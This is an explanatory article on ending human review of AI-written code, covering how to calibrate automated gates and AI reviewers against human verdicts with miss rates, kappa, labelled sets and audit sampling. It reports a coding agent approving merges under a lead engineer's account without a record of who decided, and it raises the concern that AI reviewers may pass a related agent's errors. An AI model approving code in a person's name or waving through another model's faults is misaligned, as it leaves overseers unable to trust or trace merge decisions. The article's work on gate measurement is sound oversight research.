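# Replacing human code review with automated checks: how to calibrate each check before AI-written code merges unreviewed

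## What human review does and which automated checks might replace it

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed edit to a program, called a *change*, and decides whether to *merge* it, which means accepting it into the shared codebase. GitHub calls a change a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. The practice goes back to 1976, when Michael Fagan formalised the code inspection, in which a group met and went through the code line by line. Reviewers today mostly work alone and when it suits them, in a tool that shows what the change adds and removes. They comment on specific lines, then approve the change or ask for another version.

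Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code with little or no human direction, can produce changes faster than people can read them. Some teams now rely on automated checks and let changes merge without human review. The safety of this depends on whether the checks stop the changes a reviewer would have stopped, and on what happens to the other jobs reviewers do.

### One change from task to production

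In an invented example, the support staff of an online shop want to download a customer's order history as a spreadsheet, and the shop asks a coding agent to build the feature.

| Stage | What happens | What can stop the change here |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Someone describes the export feature | Whoever sets priorities drops the task |
| Agent | The agent writes the code and some tests, and revises until the tests pass | The agent fails to finish |
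| Tests | A server runs the shop's whole test suite on the change | A test fails |
| Static analysis | Programs scan the code without running it, for instance for unsafe database queries | A finding that the team has set to block |
| AI reviewer | A language model reads the change and comments on it, approves it or blocks it | A blocking verdict, if the team has given it that power |
| Human approval | A colleague reads the change | The colleague withholds approval |
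| Merge | The change enters the shared codebase | A conflict with another recent change |
| Gradual release | A few support staff get the export, then more | A rise in errors halts the release |
| Monitoring | The team watches errors, load and complaints | An alert leads someone to *revert* the change, that is, to undo the merge |

An automated check is a *gate* only if it can stop a change from merging, and many checks can't. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes both kinds at Google. Style checks and test suites block a change until they pass or the developer explicitly overrides them. A separate system of 110 code analysers posts comments alongside the human ones, and these may not block the change. A reviewer can click "Please fix" on an analyser's comment to tell the author it needs attention, but no one does this once human review ends. A team that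 ends human review therefore has to decide, for each advisory check, whether to make it a gate or accept that its comments may change nothing unless the agent that wrote the code acts on them.

Gradual release and monitoring happen after the merge, so they cannot stop a faulty change from merging. They can limit how many people a fault reaches, but only if the fault produces a signal that somebody watches. An export that returns the wrong customer data without crashing may produce no such signal.

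### What review is for

Suppose the export passes every check and a colleague then reviews it. She might find a defect, such as the download failing for a customer with no orders. She might object that the shop already has a function for writing spreadsheets and the agent has written a second, so somebody will have to keep the two in step for years. She also learns how the export works by reading the code. If a person had written it, two people could now repair it, but because an agent did, she may be the only one. She may also see that the spreadsheet contains phone numbers, which the company decided last month to keep from support staff, so nobody wants the change in this form even if it runs correctly. If she approves the change, a named person is accountable for it.

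Review serves to find defects, keep code maintainable, spread knowledge, confirm that the change is wanted, and make someone accountable. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023), which combines five qualitative studies of review in industry, lists similar expectations, including team awareness and shared ownership of code. Confirming that a change is wanted matters especially in open source. There, according to *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), people use review to agree on whether a change belongs in the main source.

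Accountability is separate from approval. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, use "endorsement" for the clear acceptance of a particular change and "accountability" for responsibility for the code once it is merged. A team can be accountable for code that no person clearly endorsed, for instance when a repository's rules merge it automatically. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. The practitioners wanted AI-written changes to have a bounded scope, a rationale that fits the project, validation beyond the automated test run, and an identifiable owner after the merge, but they did not reject such changes as such. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that human review is now redundant, but he would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for code for which a named person must be legally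 accountable.

### What reviewers deliver

The standard evidence comes from three studies at Microsoft and Google, all older than coding agents. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed 17 Microsoft developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Of the programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about simple logic errors such as a wrong condition. Five comments were about security. The largest group, 29%, concerned improvements to readability, coding practice and dead code, and the next largest consisted of questions and answers about what the change was meant to do. Interviewees said their main difficulty was understanding the change.

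Czerwonka and his co-authors, also at Microsoft, give similar proportions: about 15% of comments indicate a possible defect and at least half concern maintainability. They report that developers spend six hours a week reviewing and that the median wait for all the sign-offs is about 24 hours. They also found that developers judged only 33% of comments on their code useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third time reviewing it.

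Review took less time at Google, where developers spent about three hours a week on it and the median review finished in under four hours. The early employee who introduced it told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand, and that catching bugs was welcome but secondary. Of 44 engineers who answered questions about one of their recent changes, two said the review comments had found a bug, and all 44 agreed that review at Google was valuable.

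Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that the 15% is a share of review comments, so it does not measure how many defects reviewers catch. If a reviewer leaves 20 comments and three are about defects, the share is 15% whether the change contained three defects or thirty. None of the three studies counted the defects that reviewers missed, so their results do not show that reviewers seldom catch bugs.

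Different checks could take over different parts of a reviewer's job. Tests can find defects, and so can formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that code has some stated property. Static analysis catches known kinds of defect and covers part of what reviewers say about style. Going by the Microsoft counts, tests alone would cover only a minority of what reviewers comment on. An AI reviewer could cover the most, since it can comment on a duplicated function as well as a bug, and can compare the change with the task description if the team supplies one. It will not catch a conflict with a decision that nobody wrote down. No automated check can spread knowledge among people or take responsibility for the code, so a team that ends review has to provide for both separately, for example by assigning each part of the codebase an owner.

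### Why teams want to end mandatory review now

The growing volume of code changes is putting pressure on human review, and the most detailed record of this comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and elsewhere, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software firm through 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of changes they merged within a year. By April 2026, about 90% of changes carried the firm's "created by AI" label. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

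Over the study period, the share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Both figures cover human-written and AI-written changes, excluding those opened by bots. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-labelled ones were no less likely to get a human review, so the firm was reducing human review of all code, not just AI-written code.

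The share of changes that received a review with a written comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment held steady at around 50%. Nearly all the lost coverage therefore came from commented reviews. These reviews did not get faster, either. Among changes that received one, the slowest tenth still took 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Overall times fell because more changes skipped commented review, and late in the period the firm began to send changes through AI review and automatic approval.

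None of this showed up in the usual quality figures. The share of reverts, often read as a sign of faulty changes, declined slightly. Developers who made an AI-labelled change were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because the firm may have put the AI label on safer changes, growing volume dilutes the revert share, and neither measure captures unnoticed defects or code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The firm also had new repositories and no cap on AI spending, so its pace may not be typical.

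Evidence from public repositories is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. About 80% of changes without detectable AI use had a formal review by a human other than the author, and the rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source changes made by a human with an AI close without explicit review.

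### Before the merge, after it, or not at all

People use "no human review" for quite different set-ups, and three arrangements need to be kept apart.

In pre-merge review, a human must approve each change before it enters the codebase. The reviewer can serve all five purposes, but changes wait in a queue until someone reviews them.

With review after merging, a change merges as soon as it passes the automated checks, and a human reads it later, perhaps the next day. The team still learns about the code, and someone checks that the change was wanted. But the reviewer can only revert or repair the change, and users may encounter a fault before the reviewer does. If the shop's export releases phone numbers on Monday, reverting the change on Tuesday does not undo the disclosure.

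With no human review, the gates alone decide, and nobody reads the change unless something breaks or a spot check happens to pick it.

A merge log does not reliably show which of these a team practises. Chung and Hassan reconstructed the histories of 29,585 changes involving AI coding tools, most of them from mid-2025. For Cursor, Devin and Copilot, agents started at least 96% of the changes but authorised fewer than 0.1% of the merges. These figures don't show whether anyone read the code before authorising a merge, and 76.5% of the changes made with OpenAI's tools had no recorded review stage. When automation executes a merge, the log records the account that executed it, not the person who decided to merge. The silent approvals in He and colleagues' data are also ambiguous, because a reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code for ten minutes or not at all.

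### Calibration, and what a green result means

A team that wants evidence before it ends human review has to calibrate its gates. *Calibration* means comparing a gate's decisions with those of human reviewers on the same changes, then using the result to set the gate's threshold. The threshold is the point at which the gate blocks a merge, such as a minimum severity for an AI reviewer's complaints. Teams usually collect the data for this comparison in a *silent trial*, also called shadow mode, in which the gate records its decisions while humans still decide every merge.

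Suppose 1,000 changes go through such a trial and reviewers block 80. The gate would have blocked 100, of which reviewers blocked 60 and accepted 40. Those 40 are *over-blocks*. The 20 changes that reviewers blocked but the gate passed are *misses*. The *miss rate* is misses as a share of all changes the reviewers blocked, which is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The *bad-pass rate* is misses as a share of all changes the gate passed, which is 20 out of 900, or about 2.2%. The gate lets through a quarter of the changes reviewers would block, but a change it passes is very probably fine.

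The acceptable miss rate depends on the code. Teams therefore sort changes into *risk classes*, groups in which a fault would do similar harm, and calibrate the checks for each class. A 25% miss rate might be tolerable for the wording of help pages but too high for payments. After a team stops reviewing every change in a class, it can keep estimating misses by giving human reviewers an *audit sample*, a random selection of the changes that passed. All these figures are measured against reviewers' decisions, so they are less reliable when reviewers approve changes without reading them.

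Most tools show a passed check in green, which means that the check ran and did not find the problem it looks for. In the shop's case, the agent wrote a test to confirm that phone numbers appear in the right column of the spreadsheet. The test passes, but the reviewer blocks the change because the spreadsheet has that column at all. More tests of that kind would not resolve the disagreement, because she objects to the task as the agent understood it.

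A long record of green results is no better evidence that a gate works. A gate that never blocked anything would have shown green on all 1,000 changes in the trial and agreed with the reviewers on 920 of them, or 92%, despite a miss rate of 100%. The gate that caught 60 of the 80 changes the reviewers blocked agreed with them only slightly more often, on 94% of changes.

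## Recording what human reviewers would block

To calculate a miss rate, a team needs to know which changes a human reviewer would have blocked. It builds a *labelled set*, a collection of changes that each carry a verdict of "block" or "accept", and runs every gate on it. Most of the verdicts in a repository's history make poor labels, although there are thousands of them and they are easy to copy.

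### Which record to use as the label

| Label | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An account accepted a particular version | Whether anyone read the code, and any condition the reviewer attached |
| Request for changes | A reviewer formally objected to a version | Objections in ordinary comments, and faults nobody noticed |
| Comment that led to a fix | The author edited the code after a comment | Whether the reviewer would have blocked the change without the edit |
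| Later revert | Someone undid the merge | Faults that the team repaired with a further change, or never found |
| Production incident | A fault did visible harm | Code that is hard to maintain or that nobody wanted, and faults that have yet to do harm |

A request for changes comes closest to what calibration needs, because it records a reviewer's objection to a specific version before that version merged. Such requests can be scarce. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports them on only 18 of 344 changes merged over 19 days at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers.

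Comments are more plentiful but need interpreting. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) examined 539 security defects that reviewers raised in two open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt. Reviewers expected a fix in 53.8% of cases, pointed out the defect without saying what to do in 39.0%, and suggested ignoring it in 7.2%. Counting only explicit demands for a fix may therefore miss many real objections, but counting every comment would include some defects that the reviewer suggested ignoring.

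Reverts are an imperfect measure of faulty code because teams often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and they also revert sound code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) leaves reverts out of its main outcomes because they can result from refactoring or redesign.

Whichever record a team uses, each label has to belong to one version of a change. Suppose the shop's reviewer blocks the first version of the order-history export because it contains phone numbers, the agent removes the column, and she approves the second version. The history shows one merged change, and if the team runs its gate on the merged version, there are no phone numbers left to catch. The set needs the first version, labelled "block". It also needs changes that never merged, since they include the ones whose authors couldn't answer the reviewer's objection.

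### Why past approvals make poor labels

*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (ICSME 2024) examined pull requests from five large projects and found that 64.7% had reviews with no comments. In a selection the researchers read by hand, superficial reviews were 3.5 times as common among reviews without comments as among those with comments. They call this superficial reviewing the "LGTM smell", after the stock phrase "looks good to me". Pull requests reviewed without comments also had more commits after approval. When that happens, Voss points out in *The Merge Is the Signature*, the reviewer has approved a version that someone then edited.

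Despite these results, a silent approval can still follow a careful review. The ratio would be 3.5 even if only 7% of comment-free reviews were superficial, compared with 2% of commented ones. The study also found no significant difference between the two groups in how often developers reopened the related issues. A reviewer may simply have nothing to say about a one-line wording change. But the history does not show which silent approvals followed a careful review.

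Company data also suggest that many changes merge with little written review. Graphite, which sells review tools, reports in *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* that 46% of changes merged since January 2023 were approved without any comment. Another 19% had fewer than three words of review. Vercel, a web-hosting company, has published its own count of approvals without comments.

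A merge is weak evidence that a second person agreed with the change, and some merges happen too fast for much reading. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, analysed 33,596 agent-written changes opened in public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Of those that merged, 57.7% did so within six minutes. Merged changes that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In repositories that received both agent-written and human-written changes, 9.6% of the agent-written ones merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, against 2.9% of the human-written ones. A developer may have read the agent's code before opening the pull request, but that developer had also requested the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account opened and merged 77.51% of merged agent-written changes and 57.63% of merged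 human-written ones.

The approval may come from an AI agent rather than a person. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, Bashi AI merged 263 changes into its main branch, excluding those from bots, and each had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's account. The lead, Manji, had made some of these decisions and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which. The other approvals came from two engineers. One of them reported that review agents read the code and draft the review, and that the engineer then checks their findings and decides. A team that used such approvals to grade an AI reviewer would partly be comparing one language model with another.

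That engineer also approved two changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. They should count as blocks in a labelled set.

Past objections are still useful for finding candidates because they show where disputed changes are likely to be, but the verdicts have to come from people who read the code for this purpose.

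### Building the set

The team first samples changes from every risk class, because a simple random sample would contain too few dangerous ones. Suppose the team makes 1,000 changes a quarter, 40 of them to payments, and reviewers would block a tenth of those 40. A random sample of 200 would contain about eight payments changes and, on average, fewer than one that reviewers would block. Taking all 40 yields about four, which is still too few, so the team has to collect payments changes from several quarters. When it calculates a figure for the whole codebase, it must weight each class by its actual share of changes, or payments will count for too much.

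Someone who won't be labelling then prepares each change. The labellers need the first version submitted for review, the task description and access to the surrounding code. They should not see the outcome, earlier comments, the gate's verdict, or any sign of whether a human or an AI wrote the code, such as an agent's account name or a co-author line. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of the 239 practitioners surveyed reported lower initial trust in AI-written changes, although their technical reasons for stopping a review were much the same as for human-written ones. The survey did not observe their actual review decisions. But if reviewers do block more readily when they know an agent wrote the code, the labels will contain objections that no check of the code could reproduce. Hiding authorship also prevents labellers from blocking a change because nobody will own the code afterwards.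 That is a legitimate reason to block, so the team should enforce ownership through a separate rule.

Two reviewers who know that part of the codebase each judge whether they would block this version of the change from merging, without seeing each other's verdict. Reviewers should be free to run the code, because both engineers at Bashi AI said that review had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. Reviewers should not use an AI reviewer because, as Manji notes, a person who checks an agent's findings may also miss what the agent missed.

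For every change they block, the reviewer records the reason, the lines concerned and the expected harm. Suppose a reviewer blocks a data export because it includes phone numbers. If the reason isn't recorded, an automated check that blocks the same export over a formatting problem would be counted as having caught the phone numbers.

When the two verdicts differ, the reviewers compare reasons, and if they still can't agree, a third reviewer decides. Sometimes one reviewer has seen a fault that the other missed. The team keeps both original verdicts so it can measure agreement.

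Before anyone tunes a gate, the team sets aside part of the labelled set, perhaps a third. People adjust thresholds, rules and the AI reviewer's instructions until the gate does well on the changes they can see. Some of that improvement comes from peculiarities of those changes, so only changes that nobody used for tuning show how the gate will do on new ones. Related changes, such as three steps of one feature, belong on the same side of the split. The held-back labels have to stay out of any repository that the coding agents or the AI reviewer can read. Once the team has adjusted a gate in response to a result on the held-back changes, it needs a new held-back set.

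Recording two verdicts on each of 600 changes takes 300 hours at 15 minutes a verdict. That is as much time as 100 Google developers together spent on code review in a week when Sadowski and colleagues studied them.

### How far reviewers agree

Suppose reviewers A and B judge 200 changes and each blocks 20, but not the same 20.

| | B blocks | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A blocks | 12 | 8 |
| A accepts | 8 | 172 |

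They agree on 184 changes, or 92%. That sounds high, but two people who each accept 90% of changes at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

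Reviewer B can be scored as if B were a gate, with A's verdicts as the reference. B passed 8 of the 20 changes that A blocked, a miss rate of 40%. If an automated gate has a 35% miss rate against A on the same changes, it reproduces A's verdicts about as well as a colleague does, and a 5% target would require closer agreement than people reach. The comparison is fair only if the gate and B are scored against the same reference. The settled labels are unsuitable because B helped to settle them, which gives B an advantage over the gate. A gate that matches a colleague isn't necessarily safe enough for payments. The comparison only shows how much of the remaining disagreement is ordinary disagreement between people.

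Published agreement figures vary widely and seem to depend heavily on the task. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters judged whether each of 150 automated checks correctly expressed a project's rule. They answered four specific questions about each check and agreed on 94.0% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.72. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 review comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and each pair agreed on between 48% and 75% of them. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), three reviewers judged whether questions about a program were relevant and reached a kappa of 0.77. Five reviewers in the same paper judged whether 18 reported mismatches were genuine and reached only 0.13, on a version of kappa for larger groups, because they differed on which behaviour the specification should retain. These samples are small and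 none of the tasks was a merge decision, but the last disagreement resembles the shop's, where the code works and people differ about what it should do.

Reviewers also often disagree in real merge decisions. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt and found opposing scores on 15% to 37% of the patch revisions studied. Patches with positive and negative scores of equal strength still merged 71% of the time, sometimes after revision. The positive score came first in 70% of patches with opposing scores, and the paper suggests that later reviewers may feel pressure to criticise a patch before it merges. Collecting each reviewer's verdict independently avoids that influence. Verdicts also depend on time and context. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written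 patches that had already been merged.

Low agreement among reviewers can make a labelled set useless. *VeeReview* (2026) tested an automated instrument on agent-written changes, but its human labels reached a kappa of 0.154, below the required minimum of 0.61. The instrument also disagreed with the labels, but the results could not show how much of that disagreement came from errors in the instrument. A team in this position should write clearer criteria and label again. If reviewers still disagree about a risk class, the team has no stable standard for a gate on that class and should keep human review for it.

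### What reviewers themselves miss

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. To find out how often, a team plants known defects in some changes and counts how many its reviewers catch. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) did this online with 146 developers, each of whom reviewed a change containing one of two vulnerabilities. Without a hint, 45% found it. Another 14% found it after a warning that the code contained a vulnerability, and 41% never did. Developers were seven times as likely to spot the well-known vulnerability, SQL injection, as the other, a failure to validate a quantity.

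Such results change how a team should interpret its gate's errors. Suppose the team plants 100 defects. Reviewers catch 45 and the gate catches 60, including 40 of the reviewers' 45. Judged against the reviewers' decisions, the gate has five misses and 20 over-blocks. But those 20 are real defects that the reviewers missed, and neither the reviewers nor the gate caught another 35.

The test also needs clean changes, or a gate that blocks everything will get a perfect score. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) used 65 planted defects and 69 defect-free changes to test automated checks followed by an AI reviewer. Of the 47 defects that reached the reviewer, it rejected between 31 and 46, depending on the model, and it wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the clean changes. The model the researchers chose had the highest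 count of each, rejecting 46 defective changes and 40 clean ones. It rejected only 44 of those 46 for the planted defect, so here too someone has to read the reasons.

Planted defects may be easier or harder to see than natural ones. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) uses documented past faults instead and argues that they give a more realistic test. A team can do the same by tracing an old fault to the change that introduced it and giving reviewers that version. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) describes a collection of this kind from Chromium OS, with 516 reviews that caught a security defect and 374 that missed one. The collection can include only the missed defects that somebody later found, so the 42% of its reviews that missed a defect is not the reviewers' actual miss rate.

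Reviewers should know in advance that the set contains planted defects, but not where or how many, because a specific warning improves their performance. The defects should go in a separate copy of the codebase that nobody can release.

### Sorting the reasons for blocking

The recorded reasons show which kind of check could replace each part of the reviewers' work. *Shipping Code Without Human Verification*, a post by Aviator, a company that sells developer tools, proposes sorting a team's last 1,000 review comments into deterministic, testable, and needing judgement. The team would then automate the first two groups and find a mix of AI and human judgement for the third. Aviator reports no results. Comments are quick to collect, but many concern matters that nobody would block a merge over, so it is better to sort the reasons in the labelled set.

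| Reason for blocking the export | What could check it |
|---|---|
| It builds a database query by joining pieces of text | A rule in static analysis |
| The download fails for a customer with no orders | A test |
| It duplicates the shop's existing spreadsheet function | Judgement, by a person or perhaps an AI reviewer |
| It shows phone numbers that support staff should not have | Judgement, until someone writes the policy down |

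The last reason can change category once the shop records its decision about phone numbers, because a test can then look for them in every export. Other reasons lie outside the code, so a check that reads only the change can't detect them. Among the abandoned patches that Hirao and colleagues studied, those with strongly opposing scores more often had external issues, chiefly release planning and someone else's parallel work on the same problem.

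A change blocked for several reasons should go under the one that is hardest to check automatically. If a test blocks the export because the download fails, the agent will repair the download and resubmit, and the export will still contain the phone numbers. Suppose reviewers block 80 changes, 60 only for reasons that rules or tests could check and 20 for at least one reason that needs judgement. Even perfect rules and tests would eventually let those 20 through, unless the agent's repairs also happened to fix the problems that need judgement.

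### Whether reviewers are the right standard

Monperrus would object to calibrating checks against human reviewers. He argues that human review of agent-written code provides "no genuine assurance", because an agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with subtle errors that are hard to see in a diff. The reviewer approves because the code looks right, the tests pass and careful scrutiny takes too much effort. If he is right, a gate that blocks only what reviewers would block provides little assurance either. Aviator takes a similar view of review but draws a more convenient conclusion, that automation only has to beat what humans were doing, "a lower bar than most teams admit".

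The evidence on silent and hurried approvals supports Monperrus's description of everyday practice. But he presents no new experiment, and his claim that reviews of agent code become rubber stamps cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues. His evidence on what agents can do comes mostly from 2022 to 2025, and much of it concerns writing code rather than reviewing it. Models have improved since, which may help his case, but he lists a direct comparison of agents and human reviewers as future research. He also leaves open whether models from the same family share blind spots. If they do, an AI reviewer could approve the errors that a related coding agent tends to make, while a human reviewer might miss different ones.

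Monperrus's objection is strongest against labels copied from the merge history. Two people who read each change carefully and independently set a better standard than the average approval, though the planted-defect experiment suggests that they too will miss many defects. A team still needs their verdicts to see what it would lose by ending review, but those verdicts can't show that the code is safe. To assess safety, Monperrus proposes measuring the share of planted or independently confirmed defects that an agent detects and the share of defects that reach production despite its approval. Neither measure depends on reviewers' verdicts.

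Grading a gate by production outcomes measures the harm the team ultimately wants to prevent, but those outcomes often appear late. *RippleGUItester* (2026) traced bugs in the Firefox browser to the changes that introduced them. Of 97,347 changes merged between May 2019 and January 2025, 11,910 (12.2%) had introduced new bugs despite automated checks, tests and human review. Users, testers or developers typically found these bugs in later versions, so a team that waited for them to surface would be grading the gate on old code, perhaps after replacing the model behind it. Grading this way also requires records that link each bug to its cause, as Firefox's do. A blocked change never reaches production, so production outcomes can't show whether the block was right.

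Serious incidents are rarer than bugs, and small counts are hard to compare. If one help-page change in 500 causes an incident, the shop should expect two incidents in 1,000 changes. If it stops reviewing help-page changes and sees four incidents in the next 1,000, the risk may have doubled. But even if the risk had stayed the same, four or more incidents would occur about one time in seven.

Production outcomes therefore arrive too late and too seldom to be the basis for ending review, but they can improve the labelled set afterwards. When the shop traces a fault to a change, it can add that version of the change to the set with the label "block". It should mark the label as coming from production, because the original reviewer may have approved the change.

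## Measuring automated checks against reviewers

Suppose the online shop runs its AI reviewer in a silent trial on 2,000 changes, and human reviewers independently judge each change as carefully as they would for a labelled set. Each change then falls into one of four groups.

| | Reviewers accept | Reviewers block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate passes | 1,440 | 60 (misses) | 1,500 |
| Gate blocks | 360 (over-blocks) | 140 | 500 |
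| Total | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |

The usual measures all come from these counts, but they divide by different totals.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate: share of bad changes that get through | 60 / 200 | 30% |
| Bad-pass rate: share of passed changes that are bad | 60 / 1,500 | 4% |
| Over-block rate: share of acceptable changes that the gate stops | 360 / 1,800 | 20% |
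| Raw agreement: share of changes with the same verdict | (1,440 + 140) / 2,000 | 79% |

"Bad" here means that reviewers would block the change. A vendor could truthfully advertise that reviewers accept 96% of the changes this gate passes, even though it also passes nearly a third of the changes they would block. Developers would probably complain about the over-blocks instead, which make up 360 of the gate's 500 blocks (72%).

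The bad-pass rate also depends on the share of incoming changes that are bad. Suppose the gate keeps its 30% miss rate and 20% over-block rate in a risk class where reviewers block 2% of changes. Out of 2,000 changes, 40 are bad. The gate passes 12 of those and 1,568 good ones, for a bad-pass rate of 0.8%. In a class where reviewers block 30%, the same gate passes 180 bad changes and 1,120 good ones, for a rate of 14%. The shop can therefore learn little about payments from a low bad-pass rate on help pages, even if the gate is equally good at both.

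### Agreement and kappa

Raw agreement again favours a gate that passes everything, which would score 90% here against the AI reviewer's 79%.

Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, correctly ranks the AI reviewer above the gate that passes everything. The AI reviewer passes 75% of changes and the humans accept 90%, so they would agree on 70% if their verdicts were unrelated (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10). They actually agree on 79%, so kappa is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.30. For the gate that passes everything, actual and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is zero.

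Kappa is useful for spotting a useless gate, but it is a poor way to choose between useful ones. It counts both kinds of error equally, so a gate with 360 misses and 60 over-blocks would also score 0.30. It also depends on the share of changes that reviewers block. In the class where they block 2%, the AI reviewer's kappa falls to 0.09 even though its miss and over-block rates are unchanged. A team should choose a gate by those two rates and use kappa as a warning that a gate may be useless.

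Some teams set a minimum agreement score before they count a model's verdicts. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency for evaluating AI applications, which counts a model judge only if its macro F1 against human labels exceeds 0.5. For the verdict "block", F1 combines the share of the gate's blocks that were right with the share of the reviewers' blocks that the gate reproduced. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "block" and "pass". The gate that passes everything would score 0.47 and fail. The shop's AI reviewer would score 0.64 and qualify despite its 30% miss rate, so the rule screens out little beyond gates that do nothing. Tan and colleagues present it as a local quality check and tell teams to choose thresholds that fit their own risks.

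Few published studies compare a working gate's verdicts with human ones. Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, require such a comparison before automated judges or thresholds can block a deployment, but they had not yet made one for their own system. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, made a small one. His gate was used to decide whether new versions of a marketing chatbot were ready for release, and it tested the chatbot's behaviour rather than code changes. Two people and a language model judged 60 of the test cases, 20 that the gate had failed and 40 that it had passed, without seeing the gate's verdicts.

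| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and first person | 66.7% | 0.167 |
| Gate and second person | 63.3% | 0.000 |
| The two people | 83.3% | 0.359 |
| Language model and first person | 80.0% | 0.444 |
| Language model and second person | 73.3% | 0.149 |

Although the gate agreed with the second person on 63% of cases, the kappa of zero means that its verdict carried no information about that person's verdict. The figures imply that this person rejected four of the 40 cases the gate had passed and two of the 20 it had failed, which is 10% of each, and that the first person rejected six of the 40 and six of the 20.

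Much of the disagreement came from response time, which people cannot judge by reading an answer. Of the 20 cases the gate failed, 16 failed because the chatbot answered too slowly. Maiorano concludes that the gate and the human judges cover different kinds of failure. That explains why the gate rejected some answers people liked, but the answers that people rejected and the gate passed are still misses. These kappas also do not describe the gate in daily use, because the sample contained one failed case for every two that passed, while an average of 97.9% of test cases succeeded in the full study.

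### When people read only what the gate blocks

Suppose the shop now lets the gate decide, and reviewers read only the 500 changes it blocks. They confirm that 140 are bad and release the other 360. The 60 bad changes that the gate misses merge unread. Every bad change in the shop's records is therefore one the gate caught, so the apparent miss rate is zero out of 140. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It arises when only patients who test positive on a quick test get the definitive one, so nobody learns which of the others were ill.

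The records also lead engineers to loosen the threshold when they shouldn't, because over-blocks are visible and annoying. The release queue then shrinks and the share of justified blocks rises, but any extra misses go unrecorded.

An AI reviewer may filter its own findings before showing them. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, points out that such a filter raises precision (the share of reported findings that are right) if it tends to drop doubtful findings, but that precision does not measure how many of the dropped findings were real. Kwon recommends treating a run as incomplete until someone has audited what it dropped.

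A shop can estimate a gate's miss rate by auditing a sample of the changes the gate passes. Here, the shop picks 150 of the 1,500 passed changes at random and gives them to reviewers, who would block six. The estimated bad-pass rate is therefore 4%, which implies 60 misses among the 1,500. The gate caught another 140 bad changes, so its estimated miss rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%. Reviewers read 650 changes (the 500 the gate stopped and the 150 sampled) instead of all 2,000.

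The sample has to be random. If engineers choose the passed changes that look suspicious, they may find more faults, but they can't extrapolate the result to the rest. A team can still read a larger share of some groups of changes than others if it records the share it sampled from each. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of language models in finance, used two model judges that disagreed on 252 of 3,000 answers. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus a sample of 252 on which the judges agreed, then weighted the two groups by how common they were.

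The shop could do the same with a second AI reviewer. Suppose it objects to 100 of the 1,500 passed changes. Humans read all 100 and would block 30. They also read a random 100 of the remaining 1,400 and would block two, which scales up to 28 of the 1,400. The estimate is 58 misses, or 3.9% of the passed changes. Without weighting, it would be 32 out of 200, or 16%. But nearly half of the weighted estimate rests on two changes, so it is less precise than it looks.

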